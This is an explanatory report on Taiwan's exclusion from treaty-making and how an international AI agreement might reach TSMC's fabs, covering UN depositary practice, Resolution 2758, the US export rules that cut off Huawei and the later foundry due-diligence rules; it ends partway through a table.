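# Taiwan's exclusion from treaties and how an AI agreement could cover TSMC

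## Why Taiwan cannot join most treaties, and what TSMC makes

Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, is an island of about 23 million people with its own elected government, courts and army. It has no seat in the United Nations, and the People's Republic of China, governed from Beijing, claims the island as its territory. Taiwan is also home to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, including the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence.

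Together, these facts create a problem for any AI agreement, meaning an international agreement that limits or monitors the development of advanced AI. No agreement with binding limits on chips exists. If governments wrote one, they would probably want it to cover the factories that make the chips. An agreement usually covers a factory when the government that controls the factory's territory ratifies it, but Taiwan's government cannot ratify most treaties.

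### How a government joins a treaty

A treaty binds the governments that agree to it. First, a representative signs the text. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can sign on their own authority, while anyone else needs a document called full powers, signed by one of those three. Signing usually commits the state to little. The state becomes bound by ratifying the treaty, which means completing its own approval procedure, often a vote in the legislature, and then issuing a formal document called the instrument of ratification. A state that missed the signing period can often accede instead, which has the same effect in one step.

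The instrument then goes to a depositary, the government or organisation that receives ratifications and decides whether to accept them. Under Article 16 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (as reproduced by italaw), consent can take effect when the instrument is deposited, when states exchange documents directly, or when the other states are notified. Large treaties normally use deposit.

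Taiwan's legislature can approve a treaty and its president can sign an instrument, but Taiwan lacks a depositary willing to accept it. The depositary for worldwide treaties is most often the UN Secretary-General, who was responsible for 436 multilateral agreements at the end of 1993, according to the United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999). Under the practice described in this manual, the Secretary-General checks whether a treaty is open to the state in question before examining its representative's full powers. If the treaty is not open to that state, the representative is not entitled to sign, even with full powers in perfect order.

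So whether Taiwan can join a treaty depends largely on the wording of the clause on who may join. The Genocide Convention of 1948 is open to UN members and to any non-member state that the General Assembly invites. Taiwan is not a member and has not been invited. Drafters later adopted a wider wording, the "Vienna formula", because permanent members of the Security Council were blocking certain states from joining the UN, a problem much like Taiwan's. Treaties with this wording also admit members of the UN's specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, where no country has a veto. Taiwan belongs to none of these agencies.

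The widest wording opens a treaty to "all States", but someone has to decide what counts as a state. Successive Secretaries-General refused to do so, calling the matter "highly political and controversial" and outside their competence. In December 1973 the General Assembly settled that the Secretary-General follows the Assembly's own practice and, where advisable, asks for its opinion before accepting a signature or an instrument. "Practice" means a clear sign that the Assembly regards the entity as a state. A month earlier, for instance, it had invited Guinea-Bissau and the Democratic Republic of Viet Nam to a conference and called them "States" in the resolution. In Taiwan's case the Secretariat relies on a 1971 resolution, which it reads as a sign that the Assembly does not regard Taiwan as a state.

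### Resolution 2758

Chiang Kai-shek's government lost the Chinese mainland to the Communists in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan, but it kept China's seat at the UN for another 22 years. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly passed Resolution 2758, which gave the seat to Beijing. The text, which does not contain the word "Taiwan", recognises Beijing's envoys as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations" and expels "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek" from the UN and its related organisations.

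Beijing holds that the resolution settled Taiwan's position even though its text does not mention Taiwan. *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, argues that the UN seats only the representatives of sovereign states and that the government on Taiwan had stopped representing any state in 1949, so it would have been wrong to name either the "Republic of China" or the "Taiwan authorities". The paper also cites opinions of the UN's own legal office that describe Taiwan as a province of China "with no separate status", and an American proposal to seat both governments, which failed in 1971. The failed proposal is weak evidence, because by the ministry's own account the Assembly never voted on it.

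Taipei's government rejects this reading. On 1 September 2026, Vice Foreign Minister Ger Baushuan opened the yearly campaign for admission to the UN by accusing China of misinterpreting the resolution (Focus Taiwan, 2026). A week later, when a reporter asked about President Lai Ching-te's description of Taiwan as a "sovereign independent nation", Beijing's spokesperson Mao Ning replied that Taiwan had never been a country and never would be (杨, 2026).

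Two Taiwanese scholars, Wu and Lin (2024), set out Taipei's legal case in more detail in *Taiwan and the Myth of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758*. They argue that the Assembly decided who represents China at the UN and left open who holds title to Taiwan. They add that Assembly resolutions are recommendations, except on internal UN matters such as the budget.

The United States agrees with part of this. In May 2024 a senior State Department official said that the resolution does not endorse Beijing's one-China principle, restrict how other countries deal with Taiwan, commit the UN to a position on Taiwan's final status or bar Taiwan from taking part in UN bodies. But the United States does not call Taiwan a state. It takes no position on sovereignty over the island and only acknowledges Beijing's position, The Standard reports.

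Taipei and Washington seem to have the stronger argument on the text alone, since the resolution covers little besides representation. UN officials have nonetheless followed a reading close to Beijing's. When Nauru tried to deposit Taiwan's ratification of the UN convention on women's rights, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon refused it, citing Resolution 2758. He wrote that the UN considered Taiwan "an integral part" of the People's Republic "for all purposes". The United States protested in July 2007. According to an American diplomatic cable that Wu and Lin cite, Ban admitted that he had gone too far and promised that the UN would drop the phrase. The UN changed its wording but did not reverse the refusal, and in May 2024 a UN spokesperson was still calling Taiwan a province of China.

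The point about recommendations probably does not help Taiwan here either. A General Assembly resolution may leave governments free to deal with Taiwan as they like, but the Secretary-General is the UN's own officer and has followed the Assembly on this question since 1973. To change that, Taiwan would need a new Assembly decision more than a better reading of the old one, and the votes for a new decision do not appear to exist. Beijing counts 183 countries that have diplomatic relations with it. That number overstates the agreement with its views. A survey by the political scientist Ian Chong, cited by Wu and Lin, found that 51 countries fully accept the one-China principle, while many others merely "acknowledge" or "take note of" the claim to Taiwan. But governments that doubt Beijing's claim may still not want to vote against it.

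### Statehood, recognition and the depositary's decision

Discussions of Taiwan often merge three separate questions. The first is whether Taiwan is a state, with a people, a territory and an independent government. Wu and Lin argue that it became one through the democratic reforms of the 1990s, while Beijing denies that it is one. The second is whether other governments recognise it, which each decides for itself. A small number do, including Guatemala as of 2024. The third is whether a treaty's depositary, which receives the documents for joining the treaty, will accept Taiwan's. The United Nations manual contains several cases in which the answer to this third question had little to do with statehood or recognition.

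During the break-up of Yugoslavia, one of the new entities asked for consultative status at the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which would have let it join certain transport treaties. Several states had already recognised it, but the UN refused the request because the entity did not yet meet the "all States" test.

The Cook Islands, by contrast, gained access to treaties by joining UN agencies. New Zealand handled their defence and foreign affairs, and for years the UN did not regard them as a sovereign state. The World Health Organization admitted them in 1984, and the Secretary-General reasoned that the General Assembly would have decided the same way. After other agencies had also admitted them, he considered them eligible to join treaties open to "all States". This precedent gives Beijing a practical reason to resist any step by Taiwan towards membership of such an agency. In May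 2026 the World Health Assembly refused to invite Taiwan even as an observer, for the tenth year in a row by Beijing's count in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the 79th WHA's Rejection of the Proposal* (2026).

Hong Kong was a party to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, without anyone claiming that it was a state, because the treaty had a clause for such cases. To let Taiwan join an AI agreement, the drafters could write a similar clause or choose a depositary other than the UN. The other Parties would have to accept either option, though, and China would very likely be one of the governments the drafters most wanted to include.

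Beijing holds that China's ratification of a treaty would also cover Taiwan, but it could not enforce the treaty at TSMC. It has no officials in Taiwan's factories and no way to make TSMC hand over production records.

### What a foundry does, and how much of the market TSMC has

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies, such as Nvidia and Apple. It prints their designs onto silicon discs called wafers in factories called fabs. It opened in 1987 and has never sold a chip under its own name. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC attributed 75% of its revenue to companies headquartered in North America and 9% to companies in China.

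Engineers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm). The numbers no longer measure any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same area. Leading-edge chips are made with the most advanced processes in volume production, which in late 2026 are the 5/4nm, 3nm and 2nm generations. The 5/4nm generation is included because many AI processors are still made with it. These include Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research. TSMC uses a broader category of "advanced" processes, which starts at 7nm and brought in 74% of the company's wafer revenue in 2025.

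Factories in Taiwan make about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), published in May. This widely quoted figure is Taiwan's share, not TSMC's, and the report gives it without a cut-off in nanometres. TSMC's own share should be slightly higher, because it is the only company that makes such chips in Taiwan and it also makes some in Arizona. Its competitors Intel and Samsung both had 2nm chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Samsung was still struggling that summer to raise the proportion of usable chips on each 2nm wafer.

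Estimates of TSMC's share of total foundry revenue, including revenue from older processes, are firmer. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung at 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC at 5.4%. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC at 73% for the same quarter. TSMC's own figure for 2025 is much lower, at 40%, because the company now measures its share of a wider market it calls "Foundry 2.0", which adds packaging, testing, mask-making and firms such as Intel that manufacture their own designs. Zeng (2026) forecasts that TSMC will have 44% of this wider market in 2026 in *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for the research firm IDC.

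### Where the fabs are

Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, and so are all of its newest processes. TSMC is ramping up 2nm production in the Taiwanese cities of Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Its first fab in Arizona has made 4nm chips in volume since late 2024. A second Arizona fab is due to start high-volume 3nm production in the second half of 2027, Manufacturing Dive reports.

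| Site | In production | Under construction | Whose territorial law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 2nm, 3nm, 5/4nm and older | Fab in Taichung for the generations after 2nm | Taiwan's |
| Arizona | 4nm | 3nm, then 2nm and its successor A16 | United States |
| Kumamoto, Japan | 16/12nm and older | Second fab, down to 3nm; stalled, according to Tom's Hardware | Japan's |
| Dresden, Germany | Nothing yet | 28/22nm and 16/12nm | Germany's |
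| Nanjing, China | 28/22nm and 16/12nm, roughly 3% of TSMC's capacity according to TrendForce | | China's |

The last column matters because a government can send in inspectors, seize records or close a factory only where its own officials and courts have authority. If the United States, Japan, Germany and China all ratified an AI agreement, each could pass laws for the TSMC fabs on its own soil. Together, those laws would cover one 4nm fab and a number of older production lines, but none of the 3nm and 2nm wafers that TSMC now makes and little of its 4nm output, because only Taiwan's government can enforce the law where those are made. New fabs in Arizona will narrow the gap from 2027 but won't close it. Governments can also put pressure on a company outside their borders, for example by setting conditions on the machines and software it buys from their own firms. That can change what TSMC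 sells and to whom, but it doesn't give foreign officials the right to enter its fabs in Taiwan.

An AI agreement might require a chipmaker to count the chips it makes, screen its buyers, admit inspectors, and limit or halt production. These four duties are the test for each arrangement that already applies to TSMC or Taiwan without ratification. The first two are easier because a company can count chips and screen buyers from its own records. Inspection requires someone with the authority to let inspectors in, and a halt would cost TSMC and Taiwan a large part of their income.

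## The 2020 US rule that ended TSMC's sales to Huawei

An American regulation made TSMC stop supplying Huawei in September 2020. Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, was probably TSMC's second-largest customer. No Taiwanese law forbade the sales, nor did any treaty Taiwan had ratified, so the case is a good first test of how far a foreign government can control a fab in Taiwan.

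### From the 2019 listing to the last shipment

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which companies may not send controlled goods without a US licence. On 16 May 2019 BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, including its chip-design arm HiSilicon and a company in Taipei. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites as the main reason a New York indictment that accused Huawei of causing US goods, technology and banking services to be supplied to Iran without permission. The notice also set a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would normally refuse a licence.

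The listing applied only to goods that fell under US export law. Most of the chips TSMC made for Huawei in Taiwan did not, so TSMC kept supplying them. TSMC does not name its large customers, but its *2019 Annual Report* shows "Customer B" growing from 8% of revenue in 2018 to 14% in 2019. Customer B was very likely Huawei, which China Economic Review's *TSMC cuts off computer chip sales to Huawei under US sanctions* describes as TSMC's second-largest customer.

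BIS closed this gap with a rule that took effect on 15 May 2020 and was published four days later in the Federal Register (2020). It changed the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which puts some goods made abroad under US export law because they were made with US technology, software or equipment. The change required foundries using such equipment to get a licence to make chips that Huawei had designed. Foundries could still ship wafers already in production until midnight on 14 September.

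The rule originally covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped this condition on 17 August 2020 (*Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*, 2020). Sellers then needed a licence for any covered chip they knew was going to Huawei, whoever had designed it. BIS also added 38 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, after adding 46 in August 2019. It replaced a temporary licence for some dealings with Huawei with a narrower permission related to cybersecurity.

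TSMC was already ending its sales to Huawei before the August change. On the *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), held on 16 July, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said that TSMC had accepted no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship it any wafers after 14 September. Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020) attributes the statement to chairman Mark Liu and adds that he did not say whether TSMC would apply for a licence. TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* confirms that it had shipped nothing to Huawei since 15 September. Some later articles put the cut-off in 2022, perhaps confusing it with the much broader US chip controls imposed on China that October.

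Huawei seems to have stocked up before the deadline. Customer B paid TSMC NT$167 billion in 2020, up from NT$153 billion in 2019, even though deliveries stopped in mid-September. Its share of TSMC's revenue fell only from 14% to 12%. The break is much clearer in the quarterly figures. According to Zhu (2021), writing for S&P Global, customers in China provided 22% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2019 and 6% in the last quarter of 2020, while North America's share rose from 59% to 73%. These figures cover every customer in each region, so they are only a rough guide to Huawei's share.

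### How the rule works

US export law applies to goods that are "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. These include all goods in the United States and all US-origin goods anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out the two main ways that goods made abroad can also be subject to the EAR.

The older and simpler way is the de minimis rule, under which a foreign-made product comes under US law if controlled American parts, and software supplied with them, make up more than a set share of its value. The threshold is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few embargoed countries. For a small number of products, such as certain chipmaking machines, BIS has set no minimum, so any amount of controlled American content counts. A finished wafer sold to China for $10,000 would need more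 than $2,500 of such content to be covered. It falls far short because it is mostly silicon, thin layers of other materials and TSMC's own work. The machines that made it don't count, because they stay in the factory.

The FDPR ignores value and looks at how the product was made. In the version that covers Huawei, section 734.9(e)(1), the first step is a product test, which a chip can meet in either of two ways:

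- The chip is the "direct product" of certain technology or software that is subject to US export law, meaning that someone used that technology or software to make it.
- The chip comes from a plant outside the United States, and the plant or a "major component" of it is itself the direct product of certain US technology or software.

In both cases the technology or software has to be in specified categories of the US control list, which cover electronics, computers and telecommunications. The chip itself doesn't have to be on the list. When BIS introduced the rule, it defined a major component as equipment essential to making the chip as designed, including testing equipment.

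The next step is an end-user test, which covers companies that BIS marks with "footnote 1" on the Entity List, including Huawei and its listed affiliates. A chip meets the test if the seller has "knowledge" that one of these companies is a party to the sale, or that the chip will go into something one of them makes, buys or orders. Under the US regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that either is true, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

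Other versions of the FDPR have a destination test instead of the end-user test. The national security version, for instance, covers sensitive goods going to certain groups of countries. Before May 2020 every version worked this way, and an ordinary phone chip was not sensitive enough to be covered. BIS's new version dropped the sensitivity requirement and replaced the list of countries with a list of companies.

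A chip that meets both tests is subject to US export law, but this alone does not block the sale. A separate provision, section 744.11, requires the seller to apply to BIS for a licence before shipping.

Suppose HiSilicon orders a phone processor from TSMC, and a fab in Hsinchu starts making the wafer. One of the fab's etching machines comes from an American supplier. The wafer contains almost no American content by value, so the de minimis rule doesn't apply. But the machine is a product of US technology, and it counts as a major component of the plant because the fab can't make the chip without etching. The wafer therefore meets the product test. It would still meet the test if the supplier had assembled the machine in another country or if TSMC shipped the wafer unfinished. The wafer also meets the end-user test, because HiSilicon is the buyer and its Entity List entry has the footnote.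 So TSMC needs a licence, which BIS will presumably refuse.

The result depends on the buyer and the date, although the machines and the process are the same:

| Wafer made in Hsinchu on US tools | Licence needed from 16 May 2019? | From 15 May 2020? | From 17 August 2020? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's design, for Huawei | No | Yes, unless production had already begun | Yes |
| Another company's design, known to be for Huawei | No | No | Yes |
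| Another company's design, for a buyer unconnected to any listed company | No | No | No |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists affiliates by name, so a company can try to avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule in November 2025, after Washington and Beijing agreed to a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

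### Why TSMC obeyed

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors on a call in July 2020 that the company would follow all the rules, "no doubt about it". An analyst on the call asked whether TSMC could build an advanced fab without any American content within five or ten years. Wei replied that this would make technological progress "extremely difficult" and that TSMC was not attempting it. American companies supply much of the software that TSMC's customers use to design chips. They also supply many of the machines in its fabs, and these machines still need spare parts and servicing after TSMC buys them.

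TSMC also had a commercial reason to comply with the rule. In 2020 it earned 62% of its revenue from customers based in North America and 17% from customers in China. It was also about to depend more on American goodwill. On 15 May, the same day that the US Commerce Department changed its foreign direct product rule, TSMC announced its first Arizona fab, with promises of support from the federal and state governments.

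Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind these rules, a company can face a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. TSMC's sales to Huawei were roughly $5 billion in 2019, so a year of illegal sales at that level could have led to a fine of about $10 billion. Criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals. BIS has enforced the FDPR, fining the American disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for selling drives to Huawei.

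BIS could also have put TSMC on the Entity List. The list's criteria allow BIS to add a company that acts on behalf of one already listed, and American suppliers would then have needed licences to sell TSMC anything covered by US export law. This threat was less credible than a fine, because carrying it out would have cut off the chip supply of Apple, Nvidia and many other American companies. But TSMC could not risk even partial enforcement, such as a delay in deliveries of a few essential tools.

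Obeying the rule cost TSMC little. Huang conceded in July that some short-term impact was "inevitable", but other customers were ready to take the production capacity that Huawei left. TSMC was forecasting growth of more than 20% in dollar terms for 2020, and had raised this to about 30% by its *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) in October. The case shows that TSMC will give up a large customer when others are waiting. It is much weaker evidence that the company would obey an order to make fewer chips overall.

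### Does the United States have jurisdiction?

International law normally lets a government regulate what happens on its own territory and what its own citizens and companies do abroad. TSMC's sales to Huawei fit neither category, because a Taiwanese company makes the chips in Taiwan and sells them to a Chinese company. The only American connection may be a machine that TSMC bought years earlier. Critics object that tools and technology have no nationality, and that selling a machine doesn't give the seller's government authority over everything the buyer later makes with it. If it did, any country that exported industrial equipment could claim authority over factories around the world.

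European governments made this objection in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that the measures violated international law, and Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts. The administration withdrew the measures that November.

The United States replies that a company that wants to use American technology has to accept conditions on its use, and that the conditions for Huawei protect the country from a security threat. BIS gave this reasoning in August 2020, when it described the aim as "limiting access to, and use of, U.S. technology" by companies that pose a risk. International law recognises some jurisdiction over foreign conduct that threatens a state's security, although governments disagree about how far it extends.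 The United States can add that its rule doesn't displace Taiwan's law, since under the regulations, compliance does not relieve a company of its obligations elsewhere.

The argument about access works well for a machine bought after May 2020, because the buyer knew the conditions. It is weaker for the machines TSMC already owned, because BIS added the condition after the sale. The security argument doesn't have this problem, but it has few obvious limits, and China could use it just as easily. The statute that BIS relies on authorises controls on items "subject to U.S. jurisdiction", so citing it assumes that the US has jurisdiction, which is the point in dispute. On balance, the objection seems legally stronger, but no international court has ruled on it, and TSMC had strong commercial reasons to comply without waiting for a ruling.

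Taiwan's government was the natural one to object, since the factories are on its territory. It did not order TSMC to keep supplying Huawei, as Britain and France had done with their companies in 1982, and it did not turn the American ban into Taiwanese law. According to the Taipei Times, Taiwan's own export-control list did not include leading Chinese technology companies until 2025. Taiwan understandably acquiesced, given that it depends on the United States for arms and had little reason to defend Huawei. But this weakens the objection in practice, because a government that lets a foreign rule operate on its territory is in a poor position to complain about it later.

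China responded in January 2021, when its commerce ministry issued rules against foreign laws whose reach beyond their own borders it considers unjustified. TSMC's annual report for 2020 describes the rules as a blocking statute that lets Chinese entities sue a multinational for damages caused by its compliance with foreign law. They can sue only if the ministry has first issued an order forbidding compliance with a particular foreign measure. TSMC warned investors of "significant legal liability" but reported no material effect so far. The company is exposed because it has a fab in Nanjing, where Chinese courts could enforce a judgment. But Nanjing accounts for only a few per cent of TSMC's capacity, so China has much less leverage over the company than the United States does.

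### What the rule could contribute to an AI agreement

Of the four duties an AI agreement might impose on a chipmaker, the FDPR clearly covers one, screening buyers. TSMC stopped selling to Huawei, which provided about an eighth of its revenue, within four months of the rule and without a Taiwanese law requiring it. But this screening depends on what TSMC knows about a buyer, and a company that orders chips for Huawei can hide the connection. BIS added separate checks for foundries in January 2025, after chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei through an intermediary.

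American officials can't use the rule to count the chips that TSMC makes. Under the rule, they get details of a proposed sale only when someone applies for a licence, and most of TSMC's sales don't need one. They also still need Taipei's permission to inspect a fab in Hsinchu.

The rule doesn't limit production either. TSMC's output for American customers grew as Huawei's orders disappeared. Washington could extend the end-user test to many more foreign buyers, but export controls don't normally apply to goods entering the United States. Capping what American companies buy would therefore take a different kind of rule. Washington could also stop American suppliers from servicing TSMC's machines, which would eventually slow production. That would punish TSMC, but it would be a very imprecise way to hold the company to an agreed number of chips.

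Other governments would also have to trust Washington to keep the rule in place. BIS can change it without a vote in Congress, consultation with Taiwan or prior public comment. The May 2020 change took effect four days before its official publication. BIS has since written versions for other Chinese companies, Russia and Belarus. The United States suspended the affiliates rule during a trade truce, which shows that it can loosen controls just as quickly. China in particular would have little reason to accept the rule as a safeguard, because the United States designed it to use against Chinese companies and can withdraw it at will.

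An AI agreement could reduce this problem by obliging the United States, as a Party, to maintain the rule and apply it to an agreed list of buyers. Taiwan would not have to ratify anything. But the arrangement would last only as long as TSMC needed American technology, and it would work better with help from the other countries that supply chipmakers. The Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. CSIS found no real equivalent of the FDPR in any allied country, so allied governments would have to rely on their own, narrower export controls.

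## How chips made by TSMC reached Huawei, and the checks that followed

In October 2024, four years after TSMC's last shipment to Huawei, analysts found a chip made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors. The order seems to have come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the US Entity List at the time. The FDPR did not stop the order because the rule requires a licence only if the foundry knows, or has strong reason to suspect, that a chip is going to Huawei. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that depends much less on what the foundry suspects, and tightened it in November 2026.

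### The Sophgo order

TechInsights, which takes chips apart to find out who made them and how, made the discovery when it opened an Ascend 910B, a Huawei processor for training and running AI models. Each foundry's process leaves recognisable dimensions and layers in the die, the rectangle of silicon that holds a chip's circuits, and TechInsights concluded that TSMC had made this one. Many analysts had assumed that the Chinese foundry SMIC made the dies for this processor.

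TSMC alerted the US Commerce Department. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, and that TSMC had stopped shipping to the company. TSMC made these dies on its 7nm process. Sophgo is affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines, so it had a plausible reason of its own to order advanced chips. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

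The teardown is strong evidence that TSMC made the die, but it can't show how the die got to Huawei. The link to Sophgo is inferred from the matching design. BIS evidently found that link convincing, because in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List in a batch of 16 companies.

Officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. That would be enough for a million Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's next processor, which combines two dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, put the number of dies at almost three million. Neither figure comes from published TSMC records, and they differ by hundreds of thousands of dies. An AI agreement that limited each country's computing power would need a much more accurate count.

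In April 2025 the Commerce Department was still investigating TSMC, and Reuters reported that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Fines are capped at twice the value of the illegal sales, so a $1 billion penalty would imply sales of at least $500 million, or about $170 per die if there were three million dies. It is unclear whether the department has since closed the case.

### Why TSMC could not rely on its customers' descriptions

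The United States has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, whoever the buyer is. The controls depend on a chip's performance, which is hard for a foundry to judge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, explains that contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and that even with the file, it can be difficult to tell how fast the finished chip will be.

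A customer can also change the product after it leaves the fab. A packaging firm mounts the die, adds its electrical connections and tests it, and can put several dies into one package. A designer could therefore order modest dies from TSMC and pay another company to combine them into a processor that exceeds the US limits.

In October 2023, BIS had already told foundries to treat a chip as a warning sign and investigate if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. But BIS later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limits. For those chips, foundries had little to rely on except what the customer told them.

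### The January 2025 rule, step by step

The new rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It replaced checks on a chip's performance with checks on its manufacturing process and number of transistors, which are easier to verify.

The first step concerns the process. If a foundry or packaging firm wants to export a logic chip made at 16/14nm or below, BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI chip designed or marketed for data centres. The same presumption covers chips with non-planar transistors, a three-dimensional design common in newer processes. The exporter then has to treat the chip as controlled unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

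1. The designer is "approved" or "authorised".
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It then attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging firm packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

For chips without HBM, the limit in the second and third routes rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

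Approved designers are companies that US officials have vetted. The original list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and the Taiwanese designers MediaTek and Realtek. BIS accepts what these companies report about their chips' performance, so they can order chips of any size. A chip that exceeds the performance limits is still controlled, but the foundry no longer has to work out alone whether it does.

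Authorised designers have not gone through this vetting. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of a group of countries that the US government considers low-risk, and neither they nor their ultimate parent can be based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They also have to give the foundry information about themselves, which it passes on to BIS. BIS originally planned to restrict authorised status from 13 April 2026 but moved the date to 31 December (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). After that, a designer will count as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days.

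The approved packaging firms matter because they are the last to handle the chip and can see how many dies go into each package. The original list had 24 firms, including Samsung, the American firm Amkor, Taiwan's ASE and TSMC.

The rule estimates the number of transistors in a package by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results. A foundry knows both numbers without opening the design file. The method often overstates the true count, since few designs fill the whole die at maximum density, but this makes it harder to cheat.

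The foundry also has to send BIS a quarterly report on any chips it makes for authorised designers that are, or that BIS presumes to be, controlled AI chips. The report gives the designer's name and address, the product names and the quantity sold. It includes a questionnaire about the customer, with warning signs such as a freight company named as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. The US law firm WilmerHale notes in *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) that these checks add to the foundry's existing duties.

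This rule would have made Sophgo's order harder to place. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer, so it would have needed an attestation based on the size of the die and the packaging. This requirement would have applied even if TSMC did not suspect a connection with Huawei. But a Chinese designer could still order a 7nm chip without a licence if the finished package stayed below 30 billion transistors.

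### What changed on 19 November 2026

BIS closed that route with a further rule, filed on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), mostly concerns data centres abroad that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chips going to companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

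For foundries, the rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a Korean trade newspaper, reports that attestations by foundries and packaging firms no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies to designers in the five countries that BIS had just added.

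These designers can now overcome the presumption only if they are approved or authorised. Designers with a Chinese parent company can't get either status under the 2025 rule, so they need an individual licence. A Singaporean designer with no Chinese owner can still apply for approval.

BIS stopped accepting TSMC's word about chips that TSMC both makes and packages, even though this was probably the most reliable attestation available. 이 describes the concern as Chinese-owned shell companies in South-east Asia that split a design into chips below the transistor limit. A correct transistor count for one package wouldn't reveal this, because the owner could connect many small chips later. Requiring a licence lets BIS examine the buyer as well as the chip.

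The drawback is that the presumption covers many chips unrelated to data centres. Manufacturers have used 16nm and 14nm processes for about a decade, and Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, warns that the rule threatens chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still adjust the rule, but it applies in the meantime.

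### A worked example

Suppose a designer in Singapore, whose parent company is in Shanghai, orders a 7nm chip for cars. Neither company is on the Entity List. The die measures 250 square millimetres, and the process fits 90 million transistors into each square millimetre, so the official count is 22.5 billion. TSMC will make the chip and package it in Taiwan, with one die in each package and no HBM.

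On 18 November 2026, BIS presumes that this is a controlled AI chip, because 7nm is below the 16/14nm threshold. The designer is not approved and can't be authorised, because its parent is Chinese. But TSMC packages the chip itself and can attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That attestation overcomes the presumption, so TSMC can ship the chip without a licence for AI chips.

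A day later, TSMC can't ship the same chip without a licence from BIS, because the designer's parent company is in China. TSMC can still measure the die and calculate that it has 22.5 billion transistors, but that count no longer removes the need for a licence.

The table shows how the answer changes with the designer and the package. It assumes that no other US restriction applies.

| 7nm chip packaged by TSMC in Taiwan | Licence needed on 18 November 2026? | Licence needed on 19 November 2026? |
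|---|---|---|
| 22.5 billion transistors, approved designer | No | No |
| 22.5 billion, authorised Taiwanese designer | No | No |
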